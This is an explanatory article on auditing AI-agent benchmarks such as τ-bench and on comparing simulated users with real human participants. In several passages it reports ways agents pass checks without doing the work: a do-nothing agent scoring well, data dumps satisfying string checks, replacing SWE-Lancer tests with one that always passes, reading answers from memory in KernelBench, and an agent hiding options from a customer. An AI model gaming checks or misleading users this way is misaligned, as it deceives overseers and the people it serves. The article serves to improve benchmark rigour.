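A published trajectory can show whether the agent or the simulated user made a mistake. Sometimes neither did, and the task itself has the wrong answer. A tester should therefore audit the test before using it to judge an agent:

1. Run an agent that does nothing.
2. Run an agent that outputs all the data it can reach.
3. Replay the reference solution, the actions that the task's author listed as correct.
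4. Read every task that no model solves.
5. Read a sample of the passes.
6. Check each answer against the policy.
7. Look for leaked answers.

The first three steps don't need a language model and cost very little. The others take people's time but can reveal errors that no automatic check would.

### Task validity and outcome validity

*Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2025) presents the Agentic Benchmark Checklist, which was drawn up after a study of 17 widely used tests of agents and has counterparts to most of these steps. The checklist separates task validity from outcome validity. A task is valid if agents with the ability the test should measure can solve it and agents without that ability can't. A private instruction that leaves out a detail the agent needs therefore makes the task invalid. Outcome validity means that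 when the check reports success, the agent really solved the task, which isn't the case if the checker accepts the wrong booking.

The checklist also covers reporting, including whether a test's makers publish confidence intervals and the scores of trivial agents. Zhu and colleagues applied it to ten tests. Seven had flaws in task validity, seven had flaws in outcome validity, and all ten had gaps in reporting.

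Someone who fills in the checklist from a test's documentation learns what its makers did, but not whether it worked. Zhu and colleagues gave τ-bench full marks on all ten items for task validity, partly because its makers described verifying the answers by hand. Five months later, an audit at Amazon found wrong answers in both its airline and retail tasks.

### What an agent scores for doing nothing

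The simplest agent that Zhu and colleagues tried on τ-bench stopped immediately, without helping the customer. It passed 38 per cent of the airline tasks and 6.0 per cent of the shop tasks. The GPT-4o agent in the original experiments had passed about 35 per cent of the airline tasks.

An agent that does nothing can pass some tasks, because the right outcome is a refusal. If a customer wants to cancel a non-refundable ticket, a good agent looks up the ticket, explains the rule and leaves the database unchanged. An agent that never reads the request also leaves the database unchanged. If the task's author hasn't listed any facts that the agent must mention, both agents pass. This was the case in 19 of the 50 airline tasks.

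A second agent, which output all the data, passed 40 per cent of the airline tasks and 9.6 per cent of the shop tasks, or one more airline task and about four more shop tasks than the first agent. The extra tasks require the agent to tell the customer something, but the checker only searches for a short string such as "4", which a copy of the whole database is bound to contain. A real agent could pass in the same way by listing every price when the customer asked for only one.

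#### Why repetition doesn't help

Running a task several times exposes an agent that succeeds by luck, but an agent that does nothing gets the same result every time, so its pass^k is 38 per cent for any k. The table compares it with three agents from the airline leaderboard that Yao and colleagues published with their code.

| Agent | pass^1 | pass^4 |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (October 2024) | .460 | .225 |
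| GPT-4o | .420 | .200 |
| GPT-4o mini | .225 | .100 |
| Agent that does nothing | .38 | .38 |

By pass^1, the agent that does nothing would come third. By pass^4, it would come first by a wide margin.

These tasks also inflate the pass^k of an agent that does some work. If s is the share of tasks that an agent passes by leaving the database alone, and the agent always does so in those tasks, then:

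pass^k = s + (1 − s) × pass^k on the other tasks

Suppose an agent always passes the 19 airline tasks that need no action and has a 50 per cent chance of passing each of the other 31. Its pass^4 is .06 on those 31 tasks but .42 on the whole test. The whole-test figure never falls below .38, however large k gets.

The real agents in the table scored less than .38 on pass^4, so they must have failed some of the refusal tasks by changing something. Refusal tasks measure something useful, since an airline would lose money if its agent granted every request, but the checker can't distinguish a well-founded refusal from silence.

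One remedy is to require an action that a proper refusal includes. *Tau3 Bench*, a guide to the newer code, lists 32 telephone tasks in which the agent should transfer the customer because the fault can't be fixed. These tasks also check the agent's actions, so an agent that leaves the phone alone but doesn't transfer the customer should fail. Another remedy is to pair each forbidden request with a nearly identical one that the policy allows, and count a success only if the agent handles both correctly. At the very least, the makers should publish the do-nothing score next to the others, as Zhu and colleagues recommend.

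### Replaying the answer and reading the runs

Replaying the reference solution can reveal a payment card that doesn't exist or a flight that has already left. In τ-bench, though, the check is partly circular because the goal state comes from the same listed actions, so repeating them will match it even if they break the airline's policy. The replay is a better test of the telephone company's tasks, where the assertions are separate from the solution. The assertion fails if the listed fixes don't restore John Smith's signal.

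The obvious tasks to read first are those that no model solves. Terminal-Bench (2026), a test of agents that work on a computer's command line, had a task whose instructions asked for a query in one database language while its checks expected another. After its maintainers changed 28 tasks in version 2.1, no task remained unsolved, so the earlier failures were not proof of what agents couldn't do.

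An auditor who reads only failed runs will find only the test errors that caused those failures. Yao and colleagues blamed the instruction for four of their 40 failed shop runs, but Amazon's auditors later reviewed all 115 shop instructions and judged 53 underspecified. The auditors may have used a stricter standard, but a vague instruction also doesn't cause a failure when the agent and the simulated user make the same guess about what it means.

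Passes can be just as suspicious as failures. Zhu and colleagues helped to repair CVE-Bench, which tests whether agents can exploit known weaknesses in web applications. For one type of attack, the agent has to make the application contact a forbidden server. Agents passed this check so consistently that the researchers suspected a bug. They found that agents could pass by contacting the server directly, a flaw that reading only the failures would not have revealed. Success rates fell by 10 per cent once the researchers closed that route.

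### Checking the answers against the policy

Cuadron and colleagues at Amazon published the most thorough audit of τ-bench's airline and shop tasks in December 2025. They reviewed every task by hand and released a corrected version, τ-Bench Verified. They estimate that the errors had limited scores to about 70 per cent on the airline tasks and 92 per cent on the shop tasks. By their count, 31 of the 50 airline instructions lacked sufficient detail, as did 53 of the shop instructions.

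The estimate for the airline fits the results of Claude Opus 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which both scored about 70 per cent on the uncorrected tasks.

#### A certificate the policy forbids

In one airline task, a customer named Ethan Martin complains about a delayed flight. In the reference solution, the agent sends him a $150 certificate. But the policy allows a certificate for a delay only after the agent has changed or cancelled the reservation, and he doesn't want either. So an agent had to break the policy to pass.

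Cuadron and colleagues removed the certificate, so a correct agent now looks up the customer and his reservation and changes nothing. The correction is clearly right, but it creates another task that an agent can pass by doing nothing. Auditors should rerun the trivial agents after making corrections.

The shop had a similar error. A customer wanted the cheapest version of an item, and the reference solution exchanged the item for itself, although the policy requires an exchange to be for a different option. The corrected solution exchanges it for another item.

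#### Zero bags or three

In another airline task, the agent books a flight for Ivan Smith. The reference solution includes no checked bags. An agent that added three free bags booked the same flight for the same price, but it failed because its final database didn't match the one from the reference solution. The corrected task accepts either no bags or three.

This helps, but it seems incomplete. If three free bags are acceptable, one or two presumably are too, yet an agent that registers one bag still fails. A rule that permits any number of free bags would cover all four cases. Alternatively, the private instruction could include the number of bags he has.

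#### Corrections that need an audit of their own

Some of the corrections are debatable. One customer wants to cancel a reservation and says the airline already approved this by phone. The original solution only looks up the booking. The corrected one cancels it, although nothing in the listed actions confirms the phone call. If the customer is lying, the corrected task rewards an agent for believing him. In the bank's tasks, by contrast, agents failed when they accepted a customer's word that the bank had approved a dispute.

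Other corrections can't affect the score under τ-bench's published rule because they don't change the final database. Some only remove a calculation from the list of actions, and others let the agent cancel two unrelated orders in either sequence. So the number of corrections is a poor measure of how badly the test misjudged agents.

### How much the corrections changed the scores

Cuadron and colleagues ran three models on both versions of the airline tasks, three times each. If the errors had simply made 30 per cent of the tasks impossible, dividing a model's original score by .70 would give roughly its score on the corrected tasks. The middle column of the table shows that calculation.

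| Model | Original | Original ÷ .70 | Corrected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 51.3% | 73% | 72.1% |
| Qwen3-Thinking | 49.3% | 70% | 58.5% |
| GPT-5 | 45.3% | 65% | 78.9% |

The calculation works for Claude, overestimates Qwen and badly underestimates GPT-5, which rose from last place to first. With only 50 tasks, GPT-5's lead over Claude could be due to chance, but its 34-point rise is far too large to be. Perhaps GPT-5 followed the written policy more closely than the other models, so it lost more points when the test's expected answers broke that policy. Cuadron and colleagues don't test this. They also added details to the private instructions, which may have made some tasks easier as well as fairer.

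In the shop, the gains were smaller, between 2.6 and 9.0 points. Claude overtook GPT-5 there, but by less than a point.

No single factor can turn an old score into a corrected one. Zhu and colleagues suggest a formula for tests whose errors nobody has repaired. If e is the share of tasks with a wrong answer, the expected true success rate is:

true rate = e + (1 − 2e) × observed rate

Their example is BIRD, a test of turning questions into database queries, where checks of 500 tasks found wrong answers in 11.65 per cent. The formula lowers the top system's score from 74.9 per cent to about 69 per cent, and its true rank could be anywhere from first to 13th. The formula assumes that a wrong answer always reverses the verdict, so that a bad solution passes and a good one fails. That assumption doesn't suit τ-bench, where most bad solutions fail even when the answer is wrong. With e at .30,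 the formula would put GPT-5 at about 48 per cent on the airline tasks, far below its 78.9 per cent on the corrected version.

### Repairing tasks or removing them

Sierra's maintainers chose to repair the tasks. In the notes for τ³-bench, Sierra reports more than 75 task fixes, based on Cuadron and colleagues' analysis, and describes four kinds of change:

- They removed incorrect expected actions, the kind of error in Ethan Martin's task.
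- They clarified ambiguous instructions.
- They fixed constraints that made a task impossible.
- They added missing fallbacks, which tell the simulated user what to do if the agent can't grant the first request.

The notes list repairs at the airline, the shop and the bank, while Sierra's announcement also mentions the telephone company.

Princeton HAL removed the faulty tasks instead. Its *τ-bench (airline, clean)* leaderboard keeps 26 of the 50 airline tasks and leaves out those with wrong passenger details, answers that contradict the policy, vague descriptions or dates in the past. The highest success rate on this reduced set is 83.1 per cent, compared with 58.8 per cent on the full set. If the same agent achieved both, it passed only about a third of the 24 faulty tasks.

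Removing the tasks with wrong answers avoids the risk of writing new answers that are also wrong, but it nearly halves an already small test. It may also remove a larger share of the hard tasks than of the easy ones, because complicated requests give a task's author more chances to make a mistake. For a test that people will use for years, repairing the tasks seems better, provided that someone who didn't write the new answers checks them.

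### Looking for leaked answers

An agent can also pass because it has already seen the answer. In December 2025, the maintainers of *TAU-bench Airline* removed all results for an agent that received worked examples before each task, because those examples included tasks from the test itself. Searching the agent's prompts and files for customer names and reservation numbers from the test would catch such a leak.

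Sometimes an agent can access the answers or the tests during a run. Zhu and colleagues report that KernelBench, a test of writing fast code for graphics processors, left the correct results in memory, where an agent's program could read them. In SWE-Lancer, a programming test, an agent could replace the tests with one that always succeeds and score 100 per cent without doing the work. Zhu and colleagues found no such access in τ-bench, whose agents can't reach the file system.

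Leaks through training are harder to rule out. The tasks and answers of τ-bench are public, and Zhao and colleagues trained agents directly on the original 165 tasks. An agent may have seen a task in training if it uses an order number or item identifier before the customer or a tool has supplied it. Keeping the tasks private gives better protection, but it also prevents outsiders from auditing the answers. Outsiders found the errors in τ-bench because its answers were public.

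### Whose failures guide the repairs

Companies that develop models have good reason to examine their own models' failures, and they often report the faults they find in the tests. Sierra acknowledges several contributions from Anthropic to τ³-bench. Work by the Chinese developer Z.AI contributed to the repair of 11 of the 28 tasks changed in Terminal-Bench 2.1. These corrections improve the tests, but they can also favor the contributing companies' models, even if every correction is right.

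Suppose agents A and B each serve the user well in 80 of 100 tasks. Errors in the test's answer key make each agent fail eight of those 80, a different eight for each, so both score 72. If an auditor reads only A's failures and corrects the eight wrong answers, A scores 80 and B stays at 72. A now ranks higher, although the two agents are equally good. Any undeserved passes that A has also remain, because the auditor didn't check A's passes.

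The bias can be worse when the right answer is a matter of judgement. Claude Opus 4.5 failed an airline task because it upgraded a basic economy ticket so it could change the flights, when the task's author expected a refusal. But for another airline task, Cuadron and colleagues give the rule as "For BE [basic economy] tickets, upgrade to economy before changing". A maintainer could make either reading official, which would help the models that already follow it.

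There is no direct evidence that the corrections to τ-bench unfairly favoured anyone. The models gained very different amounts from Amazon's audit, but this would also happen if the original errors had hurt some models more than others. Because Cuadron and colleagues reviewed every task, their audit is less likely to have this bias than a collection of bug reports from model developers.

Maintainers can reduce the risk by having reviewers work out the right answer from the private instruction and the policy before they see any agent's run. The runs they review should include passes as well as failures and come from several developers' models, with the names hidden. After correcting the tasks, maintainers should rerun every model on them. When Terminal-Bench changes the first number of its version, as in version 4.0, earlier results no longer count and testers have to run their agents again.

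## Comparing simulated results with real users

Even if every error in a test has been corrected, an agent that passes it has only served simulated users. In early 2026, two research teams paid people to play the customers in τ-bench. Both teams used the original tasks, including those with wrong reference answers, so their comparisons between people and simulated users are more informative than the scores.

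### 451 people play the customers

For *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026) recruited 451 adults in the United States. Three separate groups each covered all 165 shop and airline tasks, which gave 495 conversations. Each participant read the private instruction, typed messages to an agent built on GPT-5.2, ended the conversation when the task seemed finished, and filled in a survey. The same agent also handled these tasks with 31 simulated users.

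The agent passed 63.6 per cent of the episodes with people. It passed more when most of the general-purpose models simulated the users, up to 77.8 per cent.

In one task, a customer named Daiki Johnson returns an air purifier. When the agent asked for a name and postcode, the human participant typed "Daiki Johnson 80273", and the conversation took eight turns. GPT-4o, playing the same customer, answered in full sentences, confirmed the order number and refund method together, and finished in three turns. People sent messages of three words or fewer 29 per cent of the time, compared with 1 per cent for GPT-4o.

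The participants were also only playing the role of customers. The researchers kept a conversation only if a GPT-5 judge found that the participant had followed the instruction and answered the survey responsibly. In a check of 51 conversations, the judge rejected six of the 40 that a researcher had accepted. This filter probably removes some of the confusion and carelessness of real customers, so the true gap between simulated and real users may be larger.

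### An index with six parts

Zhou and colleagues summarise how closely a simulated user resembles people in the User-Sim Index:

USI = (D1 + D2 + D3 + D4 + (1 − ECE) × 100 + Eval) ÷ 6

The first four parts compare behaviour. For each feature, such as the share of polite messages, M is the simulated user's value and H is the value for people:

similarity = 2 × min(M, H) ÷ (M + H) × 100

GPT-4o was polite in 49.0 per cent of its messages and people were polite in 15.3 per cent of theirs, which gives a similarity of 48. The expected calibration error (ECE) measures the gap between the agent's success rates with simulated users and with people. The researchers sort the tasks into five levels of difficulty, take the gap between the two rates at each level, and average the gaps, weighted by the number of tasks at each level. Eval measures how closely the simulated user's survey answers match people's.

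| Part | What it compares | One group of people with another | DeepSeek-V3.1 | Claude 3.7 Sonnet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| D1 | Style, such as length and politeness | 87.4 | 45.1 | 26.4 |
| D2 | How much information the user gives, and how early | 97.9 | 86.6 | 71.2 |
| D3 | Questions, doubt and certainty | 88.0 | 74.5 | 50.8 |
| D4 | Frustration, accusations and changes of approach | 93.5 | 87.6 | 48.9 |
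| (1 − ECE) × 100 | The agent's success rate | 91.9 | 88.1 | 91.9 |
| Eval | Survey answers | 97.4 | 74.3 | 72.7 |
| USI | Average of the six | 92.7 | 76.0 | 60.3 |

DeepSeek-V3.1 had the highest index of the 31 simulated users. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had one of the lowest, yet it reproduced the agent's success rate as closely as one group of people reproduced another's. Most of the simulated users scored between 81 and 92 on this part of the index, so it can change the total by only about two points, while D4 can change it by seven. The index therefore mostly measures whether a simulated user writes and reacts like a person. For someone who only wants a trustworthy success rate, the calibration error alone is more useful.

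More capable models weren't reliably better at simulating users. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 61.7 on the index, well below the much older Gemini 2.0 Flash, which scored 74.7. Only OpenAI's GPT models got better at simulating users as their general ability improved.

### When the customer and the checker disagree

The survey asked participants whether the agent had completed their task. They judged 70.6 per cent of the episodes that the checker had scored 0 (about 127 of 180) to be successful, and 33 per cent of those scored 1 (about 104 of 315) to be failures or only partial successes. Participants were therefore no more likely to call an episode successful if it had passed the check than if it had failed. Their ratings of the agent's efficiency and overall performance were also almost the same in both groups.

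Correct refusals may explain much of the disagreement about passes. One of the survey answers was "No", because of a policy issue that the agent had clearly explained. The checker passed 81 per cent of the episodes with this answer, as it should if the refusals were correct. Zhou and colleagues don't report how many of the 104 gave it. If the 33 per cent includes everyone who didn't clearly answer yes, the number was about 60, based on the reported association between survey answers and scores (a Cramér's V of .168, where 0 is none and 1 is perfect). In more than half of these disagreements, the customer would then have correctly reported not getting what they wanted, and the agent would have been right to refuse.

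The 127 satisfied participants whose episodes failed are harder to explain. The checker may have rejected an acceptable outcome, or the task's expected answer may have been wrong, as audits found for many τ-bench tasks. Some participants may have believed the agent had done the work when it hadn't. The chat window displayed some of the agent's reasoning and tool use, but participants couldn't inspect the final database and didn't know what it should contain. Others may have misread their instructions, asked for the wrong thing and received it.

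Several of these can apply at once. *CUEing User Simulators* (Kantharuban and Mueller, 2026) describes an episode in which a customer wanted to exchange earbuds for a blue pair at the same price or less. The agent offered one blue pair for $30.18 less, and the customer replied, "yes that looks good confirm the change". The episode failed because the shop had other suitable blue pairs, and the customer's instruction included a preference that would have led to a different one. A participant could easily call this a success, even though the agent hid the other options.

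#### What the data can separate

Kantharuban and Mueller reused 483 of these human episodes and had GPT-5.6 Terra label the main cause of each failure, after a researcher had corrected its labels on three practice batches. It attributed 21 per cent of the failures to the user. Their other figures imply that it attributed roughly half to the agent and the rest to the test software, for example when a conversation reached its length limit. This suggests that many of the satisfied customers were badly served without knowing it. But the model treated each task's success criteria as correct, so it would have counted an error in those criteria as a mistake by the agent.

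Researchers can also disagree about whether the agent or the user caused a failure. Both papers quote what appears to be the same conversation, in which a customer tells the agent that it has the wrong reservation. Zhou and colleagues present the customer's remark as a blunt human reaction to an agent's error. Kantharuban and Mueller attribute the failure to the user, who had given the agent that reservation number.

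The researchers could learn more from their existing data by scoring the recorded conversations against the corrected answers, which would show how many of the 127 failures came from flawed tasks. Three people attempted each task, so if all three failed a task but called it successful, the expected answer may well be wrong. Finding out whether the checker was too strict or the customer was misled requires new data, because someone has to show participants the final record and ask them again whether the task succeeded.

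A simulated user's survey answers can't replace people's answers. GPT-5.1 rated the agent's human-likeness higher than people did, by about half the scale, but was slightly stricter about whether the task was complete.

### Eighteen tasks in four countries

In *Lost in Simulation*, Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026) used fewer tasks and a more varied group of people. They first ran the shop tasks five times with GPT-4o as both the agent and the simulated user. They then chose three tasks at each of six difficulty levels, defined by how many of the five runs succeeded, from zero to five. Participants in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria each attempted four of these 18 tasks with a GPT-4o agent.

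The agent passed 45.2 per cent of the episodes with US participants, compared with 50 per cent with simulated users on the same tasks. The gaps were larger at individual difficulty levels, averaging 15.1 percentage points across all six. On the hardest tasks, where the agent had never succeeded with a simulated user, it succeeded with people 30.8 per cent of the time. On tasks with a simulated success rate of 60 per cent, it succeeded with people 39.0 per cent of the time.

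The result for the hardest tasks partly reflects how the researchers chose them. An agent with a 20 per cent chance of success fails five times in a row about a third of the time, so some of the "impossible" tasks were probably just difficult, and more simulated runs would have produced successes too. When the team reran the simulation with one added instruction to be less polite, 11 of the 18 tasks changed level. Chance explains the drop from 60 to 39 per cent less well, though there were only three tasks at each level. The agent passed about 68 per cent of all shop tasks with simulated users, so repeating the 60 per cent tasks should if anything have raised their average.

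#### Differences between groups of users

The US participants were White people who said they mostly spoke Standard American English and Black people who said they mostly spoke African American Vernacular English. The agent's success rate was 50.6 per cent with the first group and 39.4 per cent with the second. The difference remained statistically significant after the researchers accounted for age, education, experience with AI and task difficulty. Among participants aged 55 and over, the rates were 52.1 and 33.4 per cent, though only 22 people in that age group spoke African American Vernacular English.

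Simulated users also predicted results less well for the second group, with an average gap of 20.3 points compared with 11.7 for the first. With this group, the agent more often chose the right action but got details wrong, such as the item or the payment method. Because race and dialect coincide in this sample, the study can't show that wording caused the difference. The difference matters to a company deploying the agent whatever its cause, and a test with one standard simulated user can't reveal it.

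Differences between countries were smaller. Among participants aged 18 to 34, the agent succeeded with 46.2 per cent in India, 43.7 in Nigeria and 43.5 in Kenya, and none of the differences between countries was statistically significant.

Seshadri and colleagues also ran all 115 shop tasks with different models playing the user. The agent's success rate was 67.0 per cent with Claude Sonnet 3.7 as the user and 75.9 per cent with Sonnet 4.5. The choice of model for the simulated user can therefore change a score by more than the overall difference between real and simulated users on the 18 tasks.

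### Does giving information early make the test easier?

Zhou and colleagues argue that simulated users put the agent in an "easy mode", partly because they volunteer everything at the start. In Jain and Sandhu's comparison, however, early disclosure barely changed the agent's pass rate, which suggests that it doesn't make tasks much easier to pass.

The two findings conflict less than they seem to. Zhou and colleagues didn't vary disclosure by itself, and their simulated users differed from people in many other ways. The better simulated users came closer to people in their information pattern (D2) than in any other kind of behaviour. One specialised model, UserLM-8B, gave nearly twice as many names, numbers and other identifiers per message as people did, yet the agent succeeded less often with it than with people. A competent agent that lacks a postcode can ask for it, which takes an extra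 turn but rarely makes the task fail.

Human mistakes are a more likely reason for the lower success rate with people. Someone who gives the wrong reservation number or chooses the wrong item can make the goal state unreachable. In Jain and Sandhu's tests, simulated users also lowered the agent's score far more by abandoning the goal than by disclosing information early. Seshadri and colleagues labelled 45 failed conversations with people and 45 with simulated users by hand. They blamed the user alone for 62.2 per cent of the failures with people, compared with 40.0 per cent of those with simulated users.

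That 62.2 per cent is much higher than the 21 per cent in Kantharuban and Mueller's analysis. The agents, participants and labelling methods all differed, and Zhou and colleagues had already filtered out participants who didn't follow the instruction, so the share of failures caused by users is uncertain. An experiment could settle the main question by giving one simulated user four versions of the same script, varying whether the user discloses information early and whether it makes deliberate mistakes.

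### Attempts to make simulated users more human

Training models specifically to imitate users hasn't solved the problem. The four specialised models that Zhou and colleagues tested had indexes between 46.9 and 67.2, all below the best general-purpose models. One of them, UserLM-8B, was trained on the user's side of real conversations, but it sometimes opened by introducing itself as a customer service agent.

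Asking a general model to behave more like a person has had mixed results. Zhou and colleagues told GPT-5 mini to reveal information gradually, vary its tone, express doubt and show frustration after errors. Some features improved, but on 50 tasks its index fell from 70.9 to 64.6 and its calibration error rose from .18 to .29. When Seshadri and colleagues told the simulated user to be less polite, the results moved closer to those of Indian, Kenyan and African American Vernacular English-speaking participants, but further from those of Nigerian and Standard American English-speaking ones. Giving the simulated user a local name and city improved the match for India but worsened it for Kenya.

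Kantharuban and Mueller compared more elaborate methods. PPol writes personas with a program improved by automated search. RealUserSim extracts a profile from a real conversation. Their own method, CUE, converts a conversation into a list of numbers that represents the user's behaviour, then turns those numbers into instructions for the simulated user. The table gives the success rate of a GPT-5.2 agent, which was 61 per cent with people.

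| Method | GPT-5.4 mini as user | Gemini 3.5 Flash Lite as user | Llama 3.1 8B as user |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain prompt | 70% | 40% | 40% |
| PPol | 39% | 27% | 16% |
| RealUserSim | 50% | 29% | 18% |
| CUE | 70% | 73% | 26% |

CUE brought the result closer to 61 per cent for Gemini, made no difference for GPT-5.4 mini and moved it further away for Llama. PPol made the conversations much more natural by the researchers' measures, but its success rates were further from the human figure than those with a plain prompt. The table also shows that simulated users don't always make a test easier, as the agent did far worse when weaker models played the user than it did with people.

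#### Sounding human and pursuing a goal

*MIRRORBENCH* (Hathidara, Yu and colleagues, 2026) measures only whether a simulated user sounds human. It compares six models with real users in 795 ordinary chat conversations, none of them customer-service tasks with tools. A language-model judge scored Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 4 Sonnet highest. USP, a small model trained for user simulation, did better than several much larger ones on some measures. But in Kantharuban and Mueller's test, the agent passed only 7 per cent of tasks when USP took the place of the human participants, and USP caused 94 per cent of the failures. A model that writes like a person in a chat can evidently still fail to follow the instructions it is given as a customer.

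An experiment by Hathidara and colleagues suggests why. They replaced the description of a user's goal with a topic of a few words. In one set of conversations, the judge then picked Claude as more human-sounding than the real user 84 per cent of the time, up from 62 per cent. But Claude's messages became less similar to the real user's. With less to accomplish, Claude could sound natural while straying from what the user wanted.

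The judge affects these results too. The similarity score for GPT-4o as a simulated user ranged from about .45 to .81 depending on which model judged it.

SimulatorArena, a 2025 comparison of simulated and real users, offers the best evidence that simulated users can stand in for real ones. According to Hathidara and colleagues, simulated users with detailed profiles ranked AI assistants much as people did in maths tutoring and document writing. The result may not carry over to customer service, because tutoring and writing involve no company policy to enforce and no database to compare with a goal state.

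In *On Evaluating User Simulators for Interactive Agents*, Zhou, Hsu and colleagues (2026) tested the measures used to evaluate simulated users. They planted ten kinds of fault in simulated users, such as approving broken work or favouring one agent, and checked whether each measure's score fell. SimulatorArena's measures detected six of the ten. The behavioural part of the User-Sim Index detected none, but it wasn't designed for the conversations in the test, which were about making things like web apps and games. The researchers' own measures detected all ten, but they had designed them in response to these gaps. They also compared six simulated users on ranking agents, matching people's overall behaviour and staying true to individual users. None came first in all three, though SimulatorArena's was the best at ranking agents.

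### A small check with people

Zhou, Sun and colleagues recommend comparing agents broadly with simulated users, then having people complete a smaller set of tasks. Their study and Seshadri and colleagues' each tested people with a single agent, so neither shows whether simulated users put agents in the right order. As with a biased judge, the order can be wrong if simulated users help one agent more than another. A tester could check this as follows:

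1. Choose 30 to 50 tasks with corrected answers. Cover every domain and level of difficulty, and include requests that the agent should refuse. Estimate difficulty from at least ten runs with several user models, so that a few unlucky runs don't make a task look impossible.
2. Have people attempt every task with every agent. Assign the agents at random, don't tell participants which one they have, and don't give anyone the same task twice.
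3. Recruit people who resemble the expected customers, and report results by group if the groups are large enough.
4. After each conversation, ask whether the participant got what they wanted, whether the agent refused something and explained why, and how much effort it took. Then show them the final record and ask the first question again.
5. Read every episode in which the participant and the checker disagree, and decide whether the agent, the participant, the task or the checker was at fault. Keep the participants' mistakes in the main results, since real customers make them too.
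6. Compare the agents task by task, with people and with simulated users, and report the uncertainty in each difference.

The number of conversations limits what the last step can show. If one agent succeeds with 80 per cent of people and another with 70 per cent, and each has 150 independent conversations, the 95 per cent margin of error on the difference is about ten points either way, which is barely enough to tell which agent is better. For a 20-point difference, about 40 conversations per agent would give the same certainty. A small check can therefore detect when simulated results rank a much worse agent first, but it can't confirm the order of agents a few points apart.
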